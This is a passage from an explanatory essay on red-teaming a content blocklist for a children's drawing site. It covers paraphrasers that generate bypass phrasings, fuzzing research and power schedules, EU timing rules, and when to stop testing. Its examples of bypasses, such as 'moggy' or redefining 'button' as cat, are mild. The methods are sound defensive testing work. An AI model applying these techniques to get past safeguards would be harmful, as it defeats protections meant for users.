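The comparison works only if the fourth paraphraser produces different phrasings from the others. A slightly larger model from the same company probably wouldn't. A model from another company, a program that translates a request into another language and back, or a group of children who don't know the list would be a better test.

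The held-back paraphraser also becomes less useful the more it is used. If the team reads its bypasses and adds patterns for them, it becomes a fourth repair tool, and the owner needs a new one for measurement. Even if the team sees only the score, it learns a little each time, because it will tend to keep changes that raise the score. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of test sets for AI models, recommends hidden or rotating portions and a log of who has accessed them. It cites test sets that replace their questions weekly or every six months.

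Some test cases stay useful longer than others. *SafeSearch* (2025) tests whether unreliable websites mislead search agents, which are AI programs that look things up online. Cases that fooled a stronger agent, GPT-5-mini, also fooled other agents more often than cases that fooled only the weaker Qwen3-8B. If filters behave similarly, the owner should save the bypasses that also get past the best learned filter available, because these are the least likely to become obsolete after the next upgrade.

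### Current guidance and rules on timing

Recent guides recommend testing throughout a system's life as well as before release. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a process in which testers first define what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. A language model then generates attacks in bulk, and human experts look for what it missed. Testers record every intermediate step the system takes and turn each attack they discover into an automated test that every new version must pass before release. The guide warns that a system that passes at launch may fail after a model upgrade.

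In the European Union, the main text on timing is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter covers companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which the law describes as having "systemic risk". Companies that sign the Code commit to three kinds of review:

- lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies (for example, after a certain time, at a stage of development, or when more people get access);
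- a full assessment of systemic risks, at least before placing the model on the market;
- a review of the company's whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate.

One such reason is that safeguards have become much less effective. A new paraphraser that gets past a company's main filter could therefore bring the annual review forward, if the filter guards against a systemic risk. Companies also monitor their models after release and must deepen their assessment if the results warrant it.

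According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* dates enforcement of the Act's rules on general-purpose models to 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

The Code sets no interval for testing a word list, and it doesn't apply to the drawing site's owner, who uses a model that another company made. The owner can still copy its structure by running a light automatic test at every trigger and a thorough one before each major release.

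### Diminishing returns in software

Each new test campaign finds less than the one before, even if the owner puts more resources into it. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much more a fuzzer finds as its computing power grows. They ran the guided fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They fuzzed each of the 263 programs in the largest group four times, for six hours each time. They fuzzed another 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, 20 times.

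Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the times recorded in each run by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so the results for large numbers of machines are too optimistic.

Each doubling of the number of machines added only about as many new discoveries as the doubling before. But more machines could find the same vulnerabilities much faster. With 512, the fuzzer would have needed less than a minute to find what one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes.

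Suppose one kind of bypass turns up in half of all tests, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on. Then 1,000 tests find about ten kinds, and a million tests find about 20. Finding the second ten takes about a thousand times as many tests as finding the first ten. But a fuzzer that runs twice as fast finds the first ten in half the time.

The pattern depends on some kinds being much rarer than others. Böhme and Falk point out that it doesn't hold if all kinds are equally common or if only one exists. Their data also included exceptions. On the network program Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, progress sped up unexpectedly after a slow period, so a fuzzer that seems to have run out of discoveries may still make more.

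Böhme and Falk tested fixed versions of their programs, whereas Shirai and colleagues studied programs that kept changing. Their data came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software at least once a day, by default for about ten minutes. They analyzed about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects, each with at least 365 measurements of how much of its code the fuzzer had run. For each session number, they calculated the share of projects in which that session found a bug:

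| Session | Projects in which it found a bug |
|---|---|
| First | 36% |
| Second | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.19% |

The rate fell quickly but didn't reach zero, even after thousands of sessions. At 2.19 percent, a project that runs one session a day finds a bug about every six or seven weeks. The fuzzer was presumably finding both old bugs it had missed and new ones developers had just introduced.

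More fuzzing is especially worthwhile after a big change. The share of code that the fuzzer ran had risen in 52 percent of the sessions that found a bug and fallen in 28 percent. In sessions that found nothing, it had risen in 21 percent and fallen in 18 percent. Shirai and colleagues think the decreases probably reflect large additions of code that the fuzzer hadn't yet learned to reach, and they recommend longer sessions after such additions.

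*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that discoveries came in occasional large spikes between long quiet periods. A few quiet weeks are therefore weak evidence that a project is nearly free of bugs.

Both OSS-Fuzz studies cover important, well-maintained projects, and Shirai and colleagues counted all bugs equally, however serious they were. Less carefully developed software could well have more bugs left to find after the first month.

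### What may differ for language

These results suggest that the drawing site should start with one intensive campaign, then do short regular runs, with longer ones after major changes. The same schedule is probably sound for filters too, but the numbers may not apply to them.

New kinds of bypass may keep appearing faster than new bugs do. In Böhme and Falk's data, each hundredfold increase in tests adds a fixed number of discoveries. Vocabulary grows faster, since by Heaps' law a hundred times as much text contains about ten times as many different words. Nobody seems to have measured which curve better describes the gaps in a blocklist.

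Fixing a blocklist also differs from fixing a program. When a programmer fixes the cause of a crash, that bug is gone for good, and only a limited amount of code could contain others. Adding *moggy* to the list closes one gap in an effectively unbounded set. If bypasses are common, the first 26 sessions may find many kinds without noticeably lowering the chance that an attacker's next attempt gets through.

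Testing a blocklist also has different costs from testing ordinary software. Running ten times as many tests on ordinary software adds little expense beyond the computing time, but somebody has to check the apparent bypasses of a blocklist, so a campaign can become too expensive long before it uses all the available computing power.

### Choosing which seeds to mutate

Making the same number of variants from every phrasing in the pool is the simplest plan within a campaign, but it wastes most of the tests on a few common kinds. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) described the same problem in AFL, which often made about 80,000 variants of each seed. When the seed is a valid image file, perhaps 90 percent of the variants are invalid, and the program rejects them all in the same way. That figure could be 99.999 percent for a seed that is already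 invalid.

Their modified fuzzer, AFLFast, instead adjusts the number of variants, which they call the seed's energy. A rule for this is a power schedule. In simplified form, it is

energy = min(*a* × 2^*s* / *f*, *M*),

where *s* is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, *f* is the number of tests so far that took the same path through the program, *a* is a constant and *M* is an upper limit. A new seed gets only a few variants at first. If it keeps producing unusual behavior, *f* stays small and its energy grows quickly. If its path turns out to be common, *f* grows and holds its energy down.

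For the drawing site, *f* can be the number of tests that revealed the same kind of bypass. If *a* = 100, and the fuzzer has chosen a *kitten* phrasing five times and seen its kind of bypass in 400 tests, the phrasing's energy is 100 × 2⁵ / 400 = 8 variants. A riddle that the fuzzer has chosen twice, and whose kind of bypass has appeared in only two tests, gets 100 × 2² / 2 = 200 variants.

In 24-hour runs, AFLFast found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times as fast as AFL, and three that AFL didn't find at all. It also reported at least ten times as many "unique" crashes, but Klees and colleagues later showed that this count can greatly exaggerate the number of distinct bugs. The widely used fuzzer AFL++ has since adopted AFLFast's schedules.

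When used for language, such a schedule can waste tests on phrasings that have lost their meaning. These phrasings all differ from each other, so a carelessly written program will treat each one as a rare new kind and spend more and more tests on it. Only bypasses that have passed the check for meaning should get extra energy. The owner still needs a separate blind run to estimate the discovery probability.

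### Dividing the work between machines and people

A power schedule makes a fuzzer faster, but it can't produce phrasings that the mutations never create. According to Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, running two fuzzers for a month is better than running one for two months. It adds that after a sophisticated fuzzer has run millions of tests, a new five-line Python fuzzer can still find many more bugs. This is a practitioner's observation, not a controlled experiment, but Böhme and Falk similarly conclude that better fuzzers help more than additional machines.

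The owner can choose between paraphrasers by comparing how many new kinds each finds per dollar. Suppose a word-swapping program costs 0.1 cents per test, including checking, and has a discovery probability of 0.2 percent. A dollar then pays for 1,000 tests, which find two new kinds on average. If a language model costs 1 cent per test and has a discovery probability of 3 percent, a dollar pays for 100 tests, which find three on average. The owner should use the language model until its discovery probability falls below 2 percent, then switch back. Small pilot runs can be misleading because a paraphraser that does poorly on average may occasionally produce the best attack. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts of rare failures can help allocate computing time more efficiently among the models that generate attacks.

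People are much more expensive. If a tester costs $60 an hour and finds two new kinds in that time, each kind costs $30. But people can find kinds that the programs would never produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends human experts particularly for attacks that have several steps or depend on context. For example, a person might tell the site that *button* means a cat, which no program that rewords one sentence at a time would do. A program can then cheaply try 200 other words in place of *button*.

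People should spend their time inventing new kinds of bypass and reading doubtful results, and let machines produce the variants. If a tester keeps finding phrasings that a synonym program could have produced, the filter's owner is paying too much for them.

### When to stop

A fuzzer can run forever, so the owner needs a rule for stopping it. *Green Fuzzing* (Lipp, Elsner et al.) says that testers usually stop when the fuzzer has found no new crashes or reached no new code for some time. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee et al.) describes stopping when progress falls below a fixed rate, such as ten new program branches in 15 minutes. Neither rule depends on how much harm an undiscovered bug could do.

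A better rule is to continue as long as the expected benefit of the next test is greater than its cost:

*U* × *H* > *c*.

Here *U* is the discovery probability, estimated from the kinds seen only once. *H* is the expected harm that finding a new kind prevents, and *c* is the cost of a test, including checking the result. To calculate *H*, the owner multiplies the damage from a bypass by the chance that somebody will exploit it, then subtracts the repair cost. The *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* gives an equivalent rule for software, to stop when finding and handling the next bug would cost more than the expected damage from leaving it.

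Suppose a cat on the drawing site leads to complaints that cost $50 to handle, the chance that anyone will use a given kind of bypass is 20 percent, and a repair costs $4. Then *H* = 0.2 × $50 − $4 = $6. If a test costs 2 cents and *U* is 0.6 percent, the next test has an expected benefit of 3.6 cents, so the owner should continue until *U* falls below $0.02 / $6, or 1 in 300.

For a filter that guards against something dangerous, *H* might be $100,000. The owner would then keep testing until *U* fell below 1 in 5 million. These harms are hard to estimate, and if *H* is wrong by a factor of ten, the stopping point is too. But an owner who writes the figures down at least has to explain why a campaign ended after 2,000 tests.

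Microsoft also describes a shortcut. The tester calculates *H* and stops after spending that much on tests without a discovery. After any discovery, the tester starts counting the spending from zero again. The drawing site would stop after 300 tests in a row with no new kind. This rule is easy to follow but depends heavily on luck. If *U* is 0.6 percent, there is a 16 percent chance that 300 tests will find no new kind, so the owner could easily stop too soon.

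An error in *U* can also make a campaign run too long. Lee and Böhme found that a tester of ordinary software who relied on the Good–Turing estimate would waste seven times as much time before stopping as one who used their corrected estimate. The difference should be smaller for a blocklist.

After stopping one fuzzer, the owner can continue the campaign by using the remaining budget for new seeds, another paraphraser or a human tester.

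Attackers make the same calculation, but with their benefit from a bypass in place of *H*. If that benefit is greater than the owner's loss, they will continue after the owner has stopped. Microsoft expects groups with political or military aims to do this, because they have large budgets and don't need to make a profit. An owner who bases *H* only on the company's losses will therefore stop too early if the main harm falls on other people.

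### Whether a weak list is worth fuzzing

If the exposure calculation shows that an attacker needs three minutes to get past a blocklist, and still needs only minutes after each repair, fuzzing it at length to find more gaps seems pointless. A hundred independent tests are enough to measure a bypass rate of 44 percent to within about ten percentage points. Another 10,000 would make that figure more precise without changing what the owner should do, which is to put a better filter behind the list. The time people spend reading those extra bypasses would be better spent on that filter.

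That is a convincing argument against long searches, but not against short, repeated runs. A typing error in a regular expression can disable a pattern, and a faulty update can stop the whole list from loading. Either could go unnoticed for months, because users don't complain about a filter that blocks nothing. Running a stored set with at least one phrasing for every entry would reveal both in seconds.

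The list's known bypasses are also useful for testing everything behind it. Suppose the owner sends 1,000 of them to the learned filter every week, and it usually lets about 370 through. If the number rises to 500 after an update, the learned filter has become worse at stopping the requests that the list can't stop. A test on ordinary requests could miss this, because the list would catch most of them.

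The owner should still look for new gaps when there are signs in the site's logs that ordinary users are finding them. A child who types *moggy* isn't sending 1,000 attempts a day, so one new entry may be enough to stop that request.
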